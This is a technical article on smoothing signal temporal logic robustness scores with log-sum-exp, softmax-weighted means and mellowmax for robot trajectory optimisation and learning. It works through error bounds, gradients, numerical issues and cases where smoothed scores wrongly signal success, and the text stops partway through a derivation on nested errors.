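# Smooth approximations of signal temporal logic robustness as training signals

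## Signal temporal logic, robustness and the reason for smoothing it

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the voltage in a circuit. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). In a later example from Maler and Nickovic, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

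Roboticists adopted STL because many of their tasks have deadlines, and because its robustness score measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement. They can optimise a trajectory or train a controller to increase this score. Robustness is computed from nested minima and maxima, which are not differentiable everywhere, so most people who want to follow its gradient first replace them with smooth functions. This introduces an error, and the smoothed score can be positive for a trajectory that violates the requirement.

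STL builds task specifications by combining elementary conditions called predicates. A predicate has the form $g(x_t) \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$, and the signed value $g(x_t)$ is the predicate margin. For example, a robot may have to enter a goal disc at some time between 2 and 4 seconds from now and never touch an obstacle. The margin of the predicate "clear" is the distance from the robot to the edge of the obstacle, negative inside the obstacle. The margin of "goal" is the radius of the goal disc minus the robot's distance from the disc's centre.

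| Formula | Holds at step $t$ when | Exact robustness at $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | $g(x_t) \ge 0$ | $g(x_t)$ |
| not φ | φ fails at $t$ | $-\rho_\varphi(t)$ |
| φ and ψ | both hold at $t$ | $\min(\rho_\varphi(t), \rho_\psi(t))$ |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at $t$ | $\max(\rho_\varphi(t), \rho_\psi(t))$ |
| always φ, window $[a,b]$ | φ holds at every step from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | minimum of $\rho_\varphi$ over the window |
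| eventually φ, window $[a,b]$ | φ holds at some step from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | maximum of $\rho_\varphi$ over the window |
| φ until ψ, window $[a,b]$ | ψ holds at some step $t'$ of the window, and φ at every step from $t$ through $t'$ | $\max_{t'} \min\big(\rho_\psi(t'), \min_{t \le s \le t'} \rho_\varphi(s)\big)$ |

The right-hand column is the spatial robustness, which *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) traces to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). The trajectory satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative.

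### Five samples by hand

With one sample per second, the task reads "eventually goal in [2,4], and always clear in [0,4]". Suppose the robot passes the obstacle at step 2 and arrives at step 3, with these margins in metres:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, $c_t$ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| goal, $g_t$ | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Eventually goal" is the maximum of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.4. "Always clear" is the minimum of the first row, which is 0.2. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the exact robustness is 0.2. The robot completes its task, and its smallest margin is 20 centimetres, at step 2. If it had passed 30 centimetres closer, the robustness would have been −0.1, no matter how large the other values were.

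An until formula would instead require the robot to stay clear of the obstacle until it reaches the goal. Each step of the window is a candidate arrival time. Step 2 scores min(−0.8, 0.2) = −0.8, step 3 scores min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1, and step 4 scores min(0.4, 0.2) = 0.2, so the maximum is again 0.2. If the robot drifts back into the obstacle at step 4, with $c_4 = -0.3$, "always clear" drops to −0.3, but the until formula drops only to 0.1 because the arrival at step 3 already satisfies it.

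Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, require robustness to be strictly positive for satisfaction, while Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, also count zero as satisfaction. The score covers only the sampled time steps, so a fast robot could clip a corner between two steps and still score 0.2. Taking a minimum over margins in metres and metres per second also compares quantities with different units. In a task that mixes distances with speeds, Damera and colleagues divide each margin by its threshold.

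### The evaluation graph and its derivative

Unrolling the formula over the time steps gives a finite graph, with predicate margins as leaves and minima and maxima as inner nodes. For the robot it looks like this:

```
min = 0.2                  (and)
├── max = 0.4              (eventually goal, steps 2 to 4)
│   ├── g2 = -0.8
│   ├── g3 =  0.1
│   └── g4 =  0.4
└── min = 0.2              (always clear, steps 0 to 4)
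    ├── c0 =  1.5
    ├── c1 =  0.6
    ├── c2 =  0.2
    ├── c3 =  0.7
    └── c4 =  1.1
```

*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2019) introduces stlcg, a toolbox that constructs such graphs in the deep-learning library PyTorch. Evaluating "always" or "eventually" from every starting step takes time linear in the length of the signal, and "until" takes at most quadratic time. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the controls is a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins. Each margin's weight is the product of the derivatives along the path from its leaf to the root, summed over paths if there are several.

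With exact minima and maxima, and no ties, each node passes its whole derivative to one child. In the example, $c_2$ has weight 1 and the other seven leaves have weight 0, so an optimiser that follows this gradient only pushes the robot away from the obstacle at step 2. If the other margins stay fixed, the score rises with $c_2$ until $c_2$ reaches 0.4. Beyond that point $g_4$ determines the score, so the derivative jumps from an obstacle sample to a goal sample and more clearance at step 2 doesn't raise the score.

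The derivative is not unique exactly at $c_2 = g_4 = 0.4$. Raising only one of the two margins doesn't change the score, while lowering either one lowers the score at the same rate. Any split of the weight 1 between the two leaves is a valid supergradient, which is the equivalent for concave functions, such as the minimum, of a convex function's subgradient. Software has to pick one split. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.amax*, amax and amin divide the gradient evenly among tied entries, whereas max and min along a single axis send all of it to one indexed entry. Two implementations of the same formula can therefore return different gradients for the same trajectory.

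Automatic differentiation, which these libraries use to apply the chain rule node by node, still runs despite this. Away from ties it returns the ordinary gradient of the exact robustness, and at a tie in a single minimum or maximum it returns a subgradient or supergradient. At ties in nested operators, it can return a vector that is neither. For example, the robustness of "A or (A and B)", with margins $a$ and $b$, is $\max(a, \min(a,b))$. This always equals $a$, so the true gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, but at $a = b$, splitting the gradient evenly at both nodes gives 0.75 and 0.25. Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, discuss a similar function that is zero everywhere. An implementation of it in TensorFlow, another deep-learning library, gave a wrong derivative at a kink.

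Such errors are less common than they may seem. Bolte and Pauwels showed in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) that automatic differentiation returns an element of a conservative field, a set of generalised gradients that gives the right rate of change at almost every point along any reasonable curve. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) reports that these elements equal the true gradient almost everywhere, for a class of functions that includes minima and maxima of ordinary distances. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, states that this is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges.

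So one can train on the exact robustness, and people smooth it in the hope of better optimisation. Leung and colleagues give two reasons for smoothing. Nested minima and maxima make many of the gradients zero, and the exact score depends on a single point of the signal, which is a problem when the signal is noisy. *STLCG++* (2025), the paper on the successor to their toolbox, cites numerical stability. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), Varnai and Dimarogonas describe a related problem, which they call shadowing. If three requirements all have margin 1, the exact score of their conjunction rises only when all three margins rise, so a learner that improves one or two of them gets no reward. A smooth function such as log-sum-exp lets every tied sample contribute.

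There is also a way to avoid gradients. For linear systems with linear predicates, mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can solve the exact problem to its global optimum. In the encoding that Tumova and colleagues describe, "eventually" receives a binary variable $\delta_t$ for each step of its window, together with the constraints

$$\rho \ge g_t, \qquad \rho \le g_t + M(1-\delta_t), \qquad \sum_t \delta_t \ge 1,$$

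where $M$ is a very large constant. A step with $\delta_t = 1$ forces $\rho = g_t$, and since $\rho$ must also be at least as large as every other margin, that step attains the maximum. The trouble is scale. Gilpin and colleagues count one new integer variable for every predicate at every time step, with a solving time exponential in their number. The five-sample task needs ten. The same two predicates over 80 seconds at 50 samples a second would need 8,000.

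### Three uses of the score

People who write of "optimising robustness" may have any of three set-ups in mind, and a smoothing error does different damage in each.

The robustness score can be used as a loss and differentiated through a model of the dynamics, provided the model is differentiable. The chain rule carries the gradient from the score to the margins, from the margins to the states, and through the model $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ back to the controls $u_t$, or further back to the weights of a neural network that produces them. The loss may be the negative score or a penalty that vanishes once the robustness $\rho$ reaches a chosen target $m$, such as the $\max(0, m - \rho)$ that Leung and colleagues use in their planning examples.

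Reinforcement learning uses the score as a scalar reward and does not need to differentiate it. The algorithm in Varnai and Dimarogonas samples a batch of controller parameters around the current estimate, runs each controller, and moves the estimate towards the parameters with lower cost, where the cost includes a penalty for negative robustness. Kinks are therefore harmless, but shadowing is still a problem because it keeps partial progress from changing the reward.

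The score can also be a constraint in trajectory optimisation, where the solver looks for the controls of least effort for which the robustness is at least zero. Damera and colleagues point out that the solver then uses both the gradient of the smoothed score, to set the direction of search, and the score's sign, to decide which trajectories to accept as feasible.

If smoothing added exactly 0.1 metres to every trajectory's score, maximising the score would still lead to the same best trajectory, whether by gradient or by reinforcement learning. But a constraint at zero would admit paths that cut up to 10 centimetres into the obstacle, and a solver that minimises effort would tend to return one of them. The penalty with a target $m$ behaves more like the constraint, because it also compares the score with a fixed number. Real smoothing errors vary between trajectories, so they can also change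 which trajectory scores best.

### Sound, lower bound, sign-preserving

A smoothed score is sound if a positive value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula. It is a lower bound if it never exceeds the exact robustness. Every lower bound is sound, and its value also guarantees a margin. If the robot's score is 0.15, then the exact robustness is at least 0.15 and the robot keeps at least 15 centimetres from the obstacle at every sample. However, a lower bound may be negative on a trajectory that satisfies the formula. If the score never lies more than $B$ below the exact robustness, it can reject only those satisfying trajectories whose exact robustness is $B$ or less.

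A sign-preserving score has the same sign as the exact robustness but not necessarily a similar size. Using its sign to accept or reject trajectories therefore gives the same results as using the sign of the exact robustness, but a score of 0.15 could correspond to a clearance of one centimetre.

"Sound" has different meanings in this literature, so comparing claims across papers requires checking which definition applies. Gilpin and colleagues call a metric sound if a positive value implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and they call the converse "completeness". Varnai and Dimarogonas call a metric sound only if it is nonnegative exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula, which comes close to sign preservation. A lower bound that is negative for some satisfying trajectories can therefore be sound under the first definition but not the second. Gilpin and colleagues note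 this difference in a footnote.

Negation turns every underestimate of robustness into an overestimate, so a guarantee that the smoothed score is a lower bound at each minimum and maximum no longer holds once a "not" is applied to the result. For example, suppose a formula ψ has exact robustness 0.05 and a lower bound gives it −0.05. The formula "not ψ" then has exact robustness −0.05, but flipping the sign of the smoothed score gives +0.05, a positive score for a formula that the trajectory violates.

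The remedy is to rewrite the formula before smoothing it, so that "not" appears only before predicates, where it flips the sign of an exact margin and adds no error. "Not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". Negating an until formula needs one more operator, release, which requires one condition to hold up to and including the step at which another first holds, or throughout if the other never does. Gilpin and colleagues observe that any STL formula can be rewritten this way, with only a linear increase in length. They call the result disjunctive normal form, but the usual name is negation normal form, which Damera and colleagues use. The rewriting doesn't change the exact robustness, since $-\min(a,b) = \max(-a,-b)$.

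## The common smooth replacements for maximum and minimum

In *Smooth Operator* (2017), Pant, Abbas and Mangharam replaced every maximum in the robustness of a temporal formula with log-sum-exp, and every minimum with the negated log-sum-exp of the negated values. They worked with metric temporal logic, an older relative of STL whose robustness has the same nested minima and maxima. Their solver used sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of quadratic approximations to the problem. Its convergence guarantees require constraints with well-behaved second derivatives, which the exact robustness lacks. The distance to a set also has kinks, so they replaced it with a truncated series of smooth wavelets. They proved that the error in the whole formula's robustness stays below a bound that can be computed in advance and shrinks to zero as the sharpness β grows and the wavelet series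 gets more accurate.

In the same year, *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) applied log-sum-exp to robustness in reinforcement learning. Other people have since used two alternatives, the softmax-weighted mean and mellowmax. For entries $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the formulas are:

| Function | Replacing the maximum | Replacing the minimum |
|---|---|---|
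| log-sum-exp | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}$ | $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta a_i}$ |
| softmax-weighted mean | $\dfrac{\sum_i a_i e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}}$ | $\dfrac{\sum_i a_i e^{-\beta a_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta a_i}}$ |
| mellowmax | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}\Big)$ | $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{-\beta a_i}\Big)$ |

The right-hand column follows from $\min(a) = -\max(-a)$. If a function overestimates the maximum, negating its inputs and output gives a function that underestimates the minimum by the same worst-case amount.

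The names vary between papers. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, call log-sum-exp "quasi-max" and the softmax-weighted mean "soft-max". Reinforcement learning researchers call the softmax-weighted mean the Boltzmann operator. In machine learning, "softmax" usually refers to the weights themselves,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta a_j}},$$

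which are positive, sum to 1 and appear in the gradients of all three functions.

For example, the goal margins at three time steps of an "eventually goal" window might be a = (1.0, 0.8, −0.5). The exact maximum is 1.0. With β = 5, log-sum-exp gives 1.063, the softmax-weighted mean gives 0.946 and mellowmax gives 0.843.

### Log-sum-exp

The size of the error becomes visible if one takes the largest entry, $M$, out of the sum:

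$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta a_i} = M + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta (a_i - M)}.$$

The largest term in the sum on the right is 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 1 and $m$. Log-sum-exp therefore exceeds the maximum by at most $\log(m)/\beta$, and it reaches this bound when all entries are equal. With two or more entries, the error is always positive. In the example, the error is 0.063 and the bound is 0.220.

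Welikala and colleagues give a tighter bound that uses the gap between the largest entry $a_1$ and the second largest $a_2$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + (m-1)e^{-\beta(a_1 - a_2)}\big).$$

This is 0.110 in the example. It would be exact if the third entry were also 0.8.

The log-sum-exp approximation of the minimum of $m$ values lies below the true minimum by up to $\log(m)/\beta$, so the score of an "always" formula depends on the length of its window. If a robot keeps a constant clearance $x$ for $T$ samples, the exact robustness is $x$ but the smoothed score is $x - \log(T)/\beta$. With a clearance of 0.5 metres and $\beta = 5$, the score is 0.04 for ten samples and drops below zero at thirteen. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026), which describes a software library for evaluating temporal formulas with interchangeable operators, criticises log-sum-exp because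 every additional step that confirms the condition lowers the score of "always".

Differentiating log-sum-exp with respect to $a_i$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta a_j}} = w_i.$$

In the example the gradient is (0.731, 0.269, 0.0004), whereas the exact maximum gives (1, 0, 0). For the smooth minimum, the minus sign in front of the logarithm cancels the one that comes down from the exponent, which leaves

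$$\frac{e^{-\beta a_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta a_j}}.$$

Gilpin and colleagues print this gradient with $e^{+\beta a_i}$ in both places, which appears to be a sign error. For the robot's clearances in the five-sample task, the correct formula puts 81% of the weight on the sample at 0.2 metres, while the printed one puts 86% on the sample at 1.5 metres, where the robot is farthest from the obstacle. The later paper by Welikala and colleagues, who share a co-author with Gilpin, has the correct version. The error would affect only people who write the gradient by hand, because automatic differentiation works from the function itself.

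Similar misprints appear elsewhere. One equation in Welikala and colleagues has a stray minus sign in front of log-sum-exp, though their table of formulas is right. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) reverses the error bound for the smooth minimum, as if the approximation overestimated the true minimum. A quick check for hand-written gradients is whether the derivatives sum to 1, as they must because adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to all three functions. This catches a stray minus sign in front of the whole formula but not the error in Gilpin's paper, because the wrong weights also sum to 1. Comparing the gradient with finite differences catches both.

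### The softmax-weighted mean

An average can't exceed its largest entry, so the softmax-weighted mean, $S = \sum_i w_i a_i$, lies at or below the maximum. Its mirror image lies at or above the minimum. With the entries sorted from largest to smallest, Gilpin and colleagues, who use it for the maximum, bound the error by

$$\max(a) - S \le \frac{a_1 - a_m}{1 + \frac{e^{\beta(a_1 - a_2)}}{m-1}}.$$

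The bound is 0.64 in the example, while the actual error is 0.054. The gap can be far larger. For the entries (1, 1, −100), the bound is about 67 at any β, but at β = 5 the error is practically zero because the third entry has almost no weight. The bound is exact when all entries except the largest are equal.

That case also gives a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the spread. Suppose that $m-1$ entries lie a distance $d$ below the largest one. The error is then

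$$\frac{(m-1)\,d}{m-1+e^{\beta d}}.$$

The error is small when $d$ is small, because the lower entries can't pull the average down by much, and when $d$ is large, because they have almost no weight. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to $d$ to zero gives $(\beta d - 1)e^{\beta d} = m-1$. At this distance the error reaches its maximum, $d - 1/\beta = W\big((m-1)/e\big)/\beta$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $x \mapsto xe^x$. With three entries and β = 5, the worst error is 0.093, at $d$ = 0.293. With 100 entries and the same β, it is 0.53, compared with 0.92 for log-sum-exp.

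Unequal lower entries can't do worse. At the worst vector, moving any of the lower entries slightly must leave $S$ unchanged, and the gradient shows that this happens at only one height. To derive the gradient, note that each weight responds to $a_i$ as well:

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial a_i} = \beta w_i(\delta_{ij} - w_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. By the product rule,

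$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = w_i + \beta w_i\Big(a_i - \sum_j w_j a_j\Big) = w_i\big[1 + \beta(a_i - S)\big].$$

For the minimum, the weights use $e^{-\beta a_i}$ and the bracket becomes $1 - \beta(a_i - S)$, where $S$ is now the smooth minimum.

The bracket is negative for every entry more than $1/\beta$ below $S$. The softmax-weighted mean is therefore not monotone, and improving a poor sample can lower the score. In the example, the gradient is (0.929, 0.073, −0.0025). If the third entry rises from −0.5 to 0.7, the score drops from 0.946 to 0.912, and it returns to 0.946 only when the third entry reaches about 0.94. Raising a low entry also increases its weight in the average, and this outweighs the improvement in the entry itself until the entry is close to the top. Kogkalidis, whose library automatically searches for such violations, found the same problem in a two-step "eventually"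 with one high value and one low one.

Even derivatives as small as −0.0025 can add up over a long window. Suppose one of 100 samples has a margin of 1 and the other 99 have a margin of 0, again with β = 5. The derivative is 1.8 for the high sample and about −0.008 for each of the others. Those 99 derivatives add up to about −0.8, so raising all the low samples by a centimetre would lower the score by about 0.8 centimetres.

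For the robot's five clearances, the smooth minimum is 0.287, so its derivative is negative with respect to every clearance above 0.487. Only the clearance of 0.2 metres, at step 2, is below that. An optimiser that follows this gradient pushes the robot away from the obstacle at step 2 and towards it at the other four steps. The derivatives at those four steps are small (from −0.006 to −0.071, against 1.167 at step 2), but they have the wrong sign.

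These negative derivatives also make the softmax-weighted mean more sensitive to errors in the margins. If every margin changes by at most one centimetre, the exact minimum, log-sum-exp and mellowmax each change by at most one centimetre. The softmax-weighted mean can change by more. In the robot's case, the absolute values of its derivatives sum to 1.33, so small margin errors can grow by a third.

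Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call a function without this amplification a non-expansion. They constructed a decision problem with two states and two actions in which a standard learning algorithm, using the softmax-weighted mean at β = 16.55, never reached stable value estimates because it kept moving between two fixed points. The instability arises because the algorithm repeatedly feeds the operator's output back into it. Each node in an STL formula is evaluated only once per trajectory, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

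### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax as the remedy and gave it its name, though they point out that power engineers had already used the function. It is also known as log-average-exp. Since the factor $1/m$ comes out of the logarithm as a constant,

$$\text{mellowmax}(a) = \text{log-sum-exp}(a) - \frac{\log m}{\beta}.$$

In the example, mellowmax is 1.063 − 0.220 = 0.843. The subtraction removes the largest possible overestimate, so mellowmax never exceeds the maximum, but it can be up to $\log(m)/\beta$ lower.

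Mellowmax is exact when all entries are equal, which is where log-sum-exp has its largest error. A condition that holds with a constant margin therefore gets that margin as its score, however long the window is. When one entry is far above the rest, log-sum-exp is almost exact, but the error of mellowmax approaches $\log(m)/\beta$, a bound it never reaches with finite entries. This is awkward for "eventually", which requires only one good sample.

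*Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) describes a compiler for STL-like specifications. The compiler corrects log-sum-exp by subtracting $\log(2)/\beta$ at each "or" of two formulas, which gives mellowmax on two entries.

The constant disappears in differentiation, so the gradient of mellowmax is also $w_i$. This is always positive, so mellowmax is monotone. For a formula with a single maximum, gradient ascent takes the same steps on log-sum-exp and mellowmax. This no longer holds when the formula has several levels, because a shift in one node's value changes its weight at the node above.

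In the five-sample task with β = 5, the choice of smooth replacement changes which subformula receives most of the gradient. With log-sum-exp throughout, "eventually goal" has a value of 0.441 and "always clear" a value of 0.159, and "always clear" receives 80% of the gradient. With mellowmax and its mirror image, the first value drops by $\log(3)/5$ to 0.221 and the second rises by $\log(5)/5$ to 0.480. "Eventually goal" now has the lower value, and "always clear" receives only 21% of the gradient, whereas it receives all of it with the exact score. The smoothed score of the whole formula is 0.115 with log-sum-exp and 0.311 with mellowmax, compared with an exact robustness of 0.2.

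The functions also differ in curvature. Log-sum-exp and mellowmax are convex and their counterparts for the minimum are concave, but the softmax-weighted mean is neither. The method in *STLCCP* (Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka, 2025) needs functions known to be convex or concave because it splits a planning problem into convex and concave parts and replaces only the concave parts with linear approximations at each iteration. The paper also notes that the curvature of mellowmax is at most β in any direction, so a lower β makes these approximations more accurate. It reverses the sign of robustness, which turns "or" and "eventually" into minima, so it uses "mellowmin" where the usual convention would use mellowmax.

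### From the average to the maximum

All three functions tend to the maximum as β grows, but they behave very differently when it is small. For the same vector:

| β | Log-sum-exp | Softmax-weighted mean | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.441 | 0.477 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 1.714 | 0.756 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 1.063 | 0.946 | 0.843 |
| 20 | 1.001 | 0.996 | 0.946 |

As β goes to 0, all the weights $w_i$ tend to $1/m$, so the softmax-weighted mean tends to the plain average, here 0.433. Mellowmax has the same limit. Log-sum-exp is mellowmax plus $\log(m)/\beta$, so it goes to infinity, and the corresponding smooth minimum goes to minus infinity. The gradient of log-sum-exp still tends to $1/m$ for every entry, so for a single node this divergence only harms methods that use the value itself, such as a constraint at zero.

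Welikala and colleagues suggest using softmax-weighted means at low β, near the averaging limit, to help find evenly robust solutions when optimising a second, more accurate score. Maximising an average improves the margins of all parts of a specification, not just the smallest one. The second score is necessary because an average can be positive even when the specification is violated.

At any sharpness β, mellowmax never exceeds the softmax-weighted mean, which never exceeds the maximum, which never exceeds log-sum-exp. Mellowmax never exceeds the softmax-weighted mean because it is the average of that mean over all sharpness values from 0 to β, and the mean never falls as the sharpness rises.

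This also explains why mellowmax converges slowly. In the table, it needs β = 20 to reach the value the softmax-weighted mean has at β = 5. When one entry is clearly the largest, the errors of log-sum-exp and the softmax-weighted mean shrink exponentially with β, but the error of mellowmax shrinks only like $1/\beta$. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) compares the two averages in reinforcement learning and also finds that the softmax-weighted mean approaches the maximum faster. Takayama and colleagues run mellowmin at β = 1000, whereas β = 10 was enough for log-sum-exp.

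### Overflow, padding and nested pairs

A direct implementation of these formulas fails at high sharpness. Single-precision numbers overflow when the exponent passes about 88, so at β = 100 a margin of one metre produces infinity. At β = 1000 the same margin also overflows double precision. If all margins are strongly negative, every exponential rounds to zero and the logarithm returns minus infinity.

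The remedy is to subtract the largest entry, $M$, before exponentiating, as in the identity that gave the error bound for log-sum-exp. Asadi and Littman recommend this for mellowmax. The largest exponent is then 0, the sum lies between 1 and $m$, and any terms that round to zero are too small to matter. For the softmax-weighted mean, one computes the weights from $e^{\beta(a_i - M)}$ but leaves the $a_i$ that they multiply unchanged. For a minimum, one subtracts the smallest entry instead.

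Padding causes a different problem. Software that processes windows of different lengths together often pads the shorter ones with a very low value, which a true maximum ignores. Log-sum-exp ignores it too, but mellowmax counts the padding in $m$. Adding two entries of −1,000 to the example vector leaves log-sum-exp at 1.063 but lowers mellowmax from 0.843 to 0.741, so the implementation has to count only the original entries in $m$. The softmax-weighted mean works with a large negative finite value, but padding with minus infinity makes it multiply infinity by zero and return "not a number".

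A similar error arises when software splits a node with many entries into nested pairs, for example by reading "A or B or C" as "(A or B) or C", or by going through a time window one step at a time. This doesn't change a true maximum. It doesn't change log-sum-exp either, because the outer exponential undoes the inner logarithm and leaves the same sum. But an average of averages generally differs from the average of all the entries. In "(A or B) or C", mellowmax gives A and B a weight of one quarter each and C a weight of one half.

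| Evaluation of (1.0, 0.8, −0.5) at β = 5 | Log-sum-exp | Softmax-weighted mean | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three at once | 1.063 | 0.9456 | 0.843 |
| first two, then the third | 1.063 | 0.9452 | 0.786 |
| last two, then the first | 1.063 | 0.9461 | 0.895 |

The softmax-weighted mean hardly changes in this example, but mellowmax changes by more than 5 centimetres either way if the margins are in metres. The problem is worse in longer chains. If a program folds five samples into mellowmax one after another, the first two get a weight of 1/16 each and the last gets 1/2, so the score depends on when the good sample occurs. The largest possible error rises from $\log(5)/\beta$ to $\log(16)/\beta$. The result still never exceeds the maximum, so checking that bound will not reveal the mistake.

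Kogkalidis avoids this by postponing the division and the logarithm until the end. For each stretch of time, the program stores the largest entry $M$ and the sum of $e^{\beta(a_i - M)}$. It also stores the number of entries for mellowmax, or the sum of $a_i e^{\beta(a_i - M)}$ for the softmax-weighted mean. To merge two stretches, it takes the larger $M$, rescales the exponential sums to that $M$, and adds the sums and any counts. The order of merging then makes no difference beyond rounding, and the program can process a long window in parallel pieces without risk of overflow.

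## When the smoothed score is positive on a violating trajectory

A false success is a positive smoothed score on a trajectory that violates the formula. It can occur only if the evaluation graph contains at least one upward error. The table shows where each function can produce such an error if it replaces every maximum and its mirror image replaces every minimum.

| Operator | Log-sum-exp | Softmax-weighted mean | Mellowmax |
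|---|---|---|---|
| or, eventually | too high: **false success possible** | never too high | never too high |
| and, always | never too high | too high: **false success possible** | too high: **false success possible** |
| until | outer maximum too high: **false success possible** | inner minima too high: **false success possible** | inner minima too high: **false success possible** |

A formula that contains only "and" and "always" is therefore safe under log-sum-exp, and one that contains only "or" and "eventually" is safe under the other two functions. This rarely helps in robotics, where most tasks involve both reaching something and avoiding something.

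One can also use different functions for maxima and minima. Welikala and colleagues compare the four ways of combining log-sum-exp and the softmax-weighted mean. Using log-sum-exp for minima and the softmax-weighted mean for maxima never overestimates the robustness, and one common repair is based on this combination. The opposite combination never underestimates the robustness. It produces many false successes, but a negative score proves that the trajectory violates the formula. Welikala and colleagues call this property reverse soundness and recommend it for falsification, where engineers search for inputs that make a system violate its specification and want every reported violation to be real.

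A different sign convention can make a paper appear to contradict the table. Welikala and colleagues define the error as exact minus smoothed, so an overestimate gives a negative error. Takayama and colleagues state that mellowmin preserves soundness, although it lies above the true minimum. They reverse the sign of robustness, so an overestimate makes a trajectory look worse than it is, which is the safe direction.

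### A near miss and a diluted collision

The two examples here are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal disc at some point in a window of 51 samples. It stops 0.05 metres short and waits there for the whole window. All 51 margins are −0.05, and so is the exact robustness of "eventually goal". Log-sum-exp adds $\log(51)/\beta$ to this, so with β = 10 the score is

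$$-0.05 + \frac{\log 51}{10} = -0.05 + 0.393 = +0.343.$$

The score has the right sign only if $\log(51)/\beta < 0.05$, which requires β above 79. The softmax-weighted mean and mellowmax both return exactly −0.05, because all the entries are equal.

The log-sum-exp of a set of margins is positive exactly when $\sum_i e^{\beta a_i} > 1$. A sample with a negative margin contributes less than 1 to this sum, but several together can exceed 1. At β = 10, two samples at −0.05 give a score of +0.019. The score also depends on the sampling rate. If the 51 samples cover one second and the software samples twice as fast, the same motion has 101 samples and scores +0.41. A robot that reaches a depth of 0.1 metres inside the goal at one sample, and is far away at all the others, scores only about +0.10, even though it completes the task.

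Averaging over many runs doesn't remove the error. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) shows that, with an outer maximum over $n$ time steps, log-sum-exp can overestimate a policy's expected score by up to $\log(n)/\beta$.

In the second example, a robot has to avoid an obstacle for 100 samples. At one sample it is 0.1 metres inside the obstacle, and at the other 99 it is 1 metre clear. The exact robustness is −0.1. With β = 1, the softmax-weighted minimum gives the collision a weight proportional to $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ and each of the other samples a weight proportional to $e^{-1} = 0.368$. The collision has the largest individual weight, but this is only 3% of the total, and the score is

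$$\frac{-0.1 \cdot 1.105 + 99 \cdot 0.368}{1.105 + 99 \cdot 0.368} = +0.97.$$

The score has the right sign when $0.1\,e^{0.1\beta} > 99\,e^{-\beta}$, which means β above $\log(990)/1.1 \approx 6.3$. Mellowmin gives +0.98 at β = 1 and needs β above 46 to get the sign right. Log-sum-exp has the right sign at every β, but its score at β = 1 is −3.6, which is of little use for measuring how severe the violation is.

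The threshold of 6.3 depends on the other clearances. If the robot is only 0.04 metres clear at the 99 other samples, the softmax-weighted minimum needs β above 26 to be negative. This is roughly the worst case, because the spread-independent error bound ensures the right sign at a slightly higher β for a collision of this depth among 100 samples, whatever the other clearances are.

False successes also matter when the formula is learned. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) considers networks that learn an STL formula to explain how they classify signals. If a signal's softmax approximation is positive but its exact robustness is negative, the signal violates the learned formula, so the formula wrongly explains how the network classified it.

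### How errors add up in a nested formula

Real specifications nest these operators, so an error at one node carries into the input of its parent. Let $O_v$ be the largest amount by which the smoothed value at node $v$ can exceed the exact value. At a leaf, $O_v$ is zero if the predicate margin is exact. If the margin is a distance to an obstacle in metres and the sensor can overstate it by 2 centimetres, $O_v$ is 0.02.

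At an inner node, suppose the children have exact values $a_i$ and smoothed values $\tilde a_i \le a_i + O_i$. First apply the true maximum to the smoothed values. If child $j$ has the largest smoothed value, then

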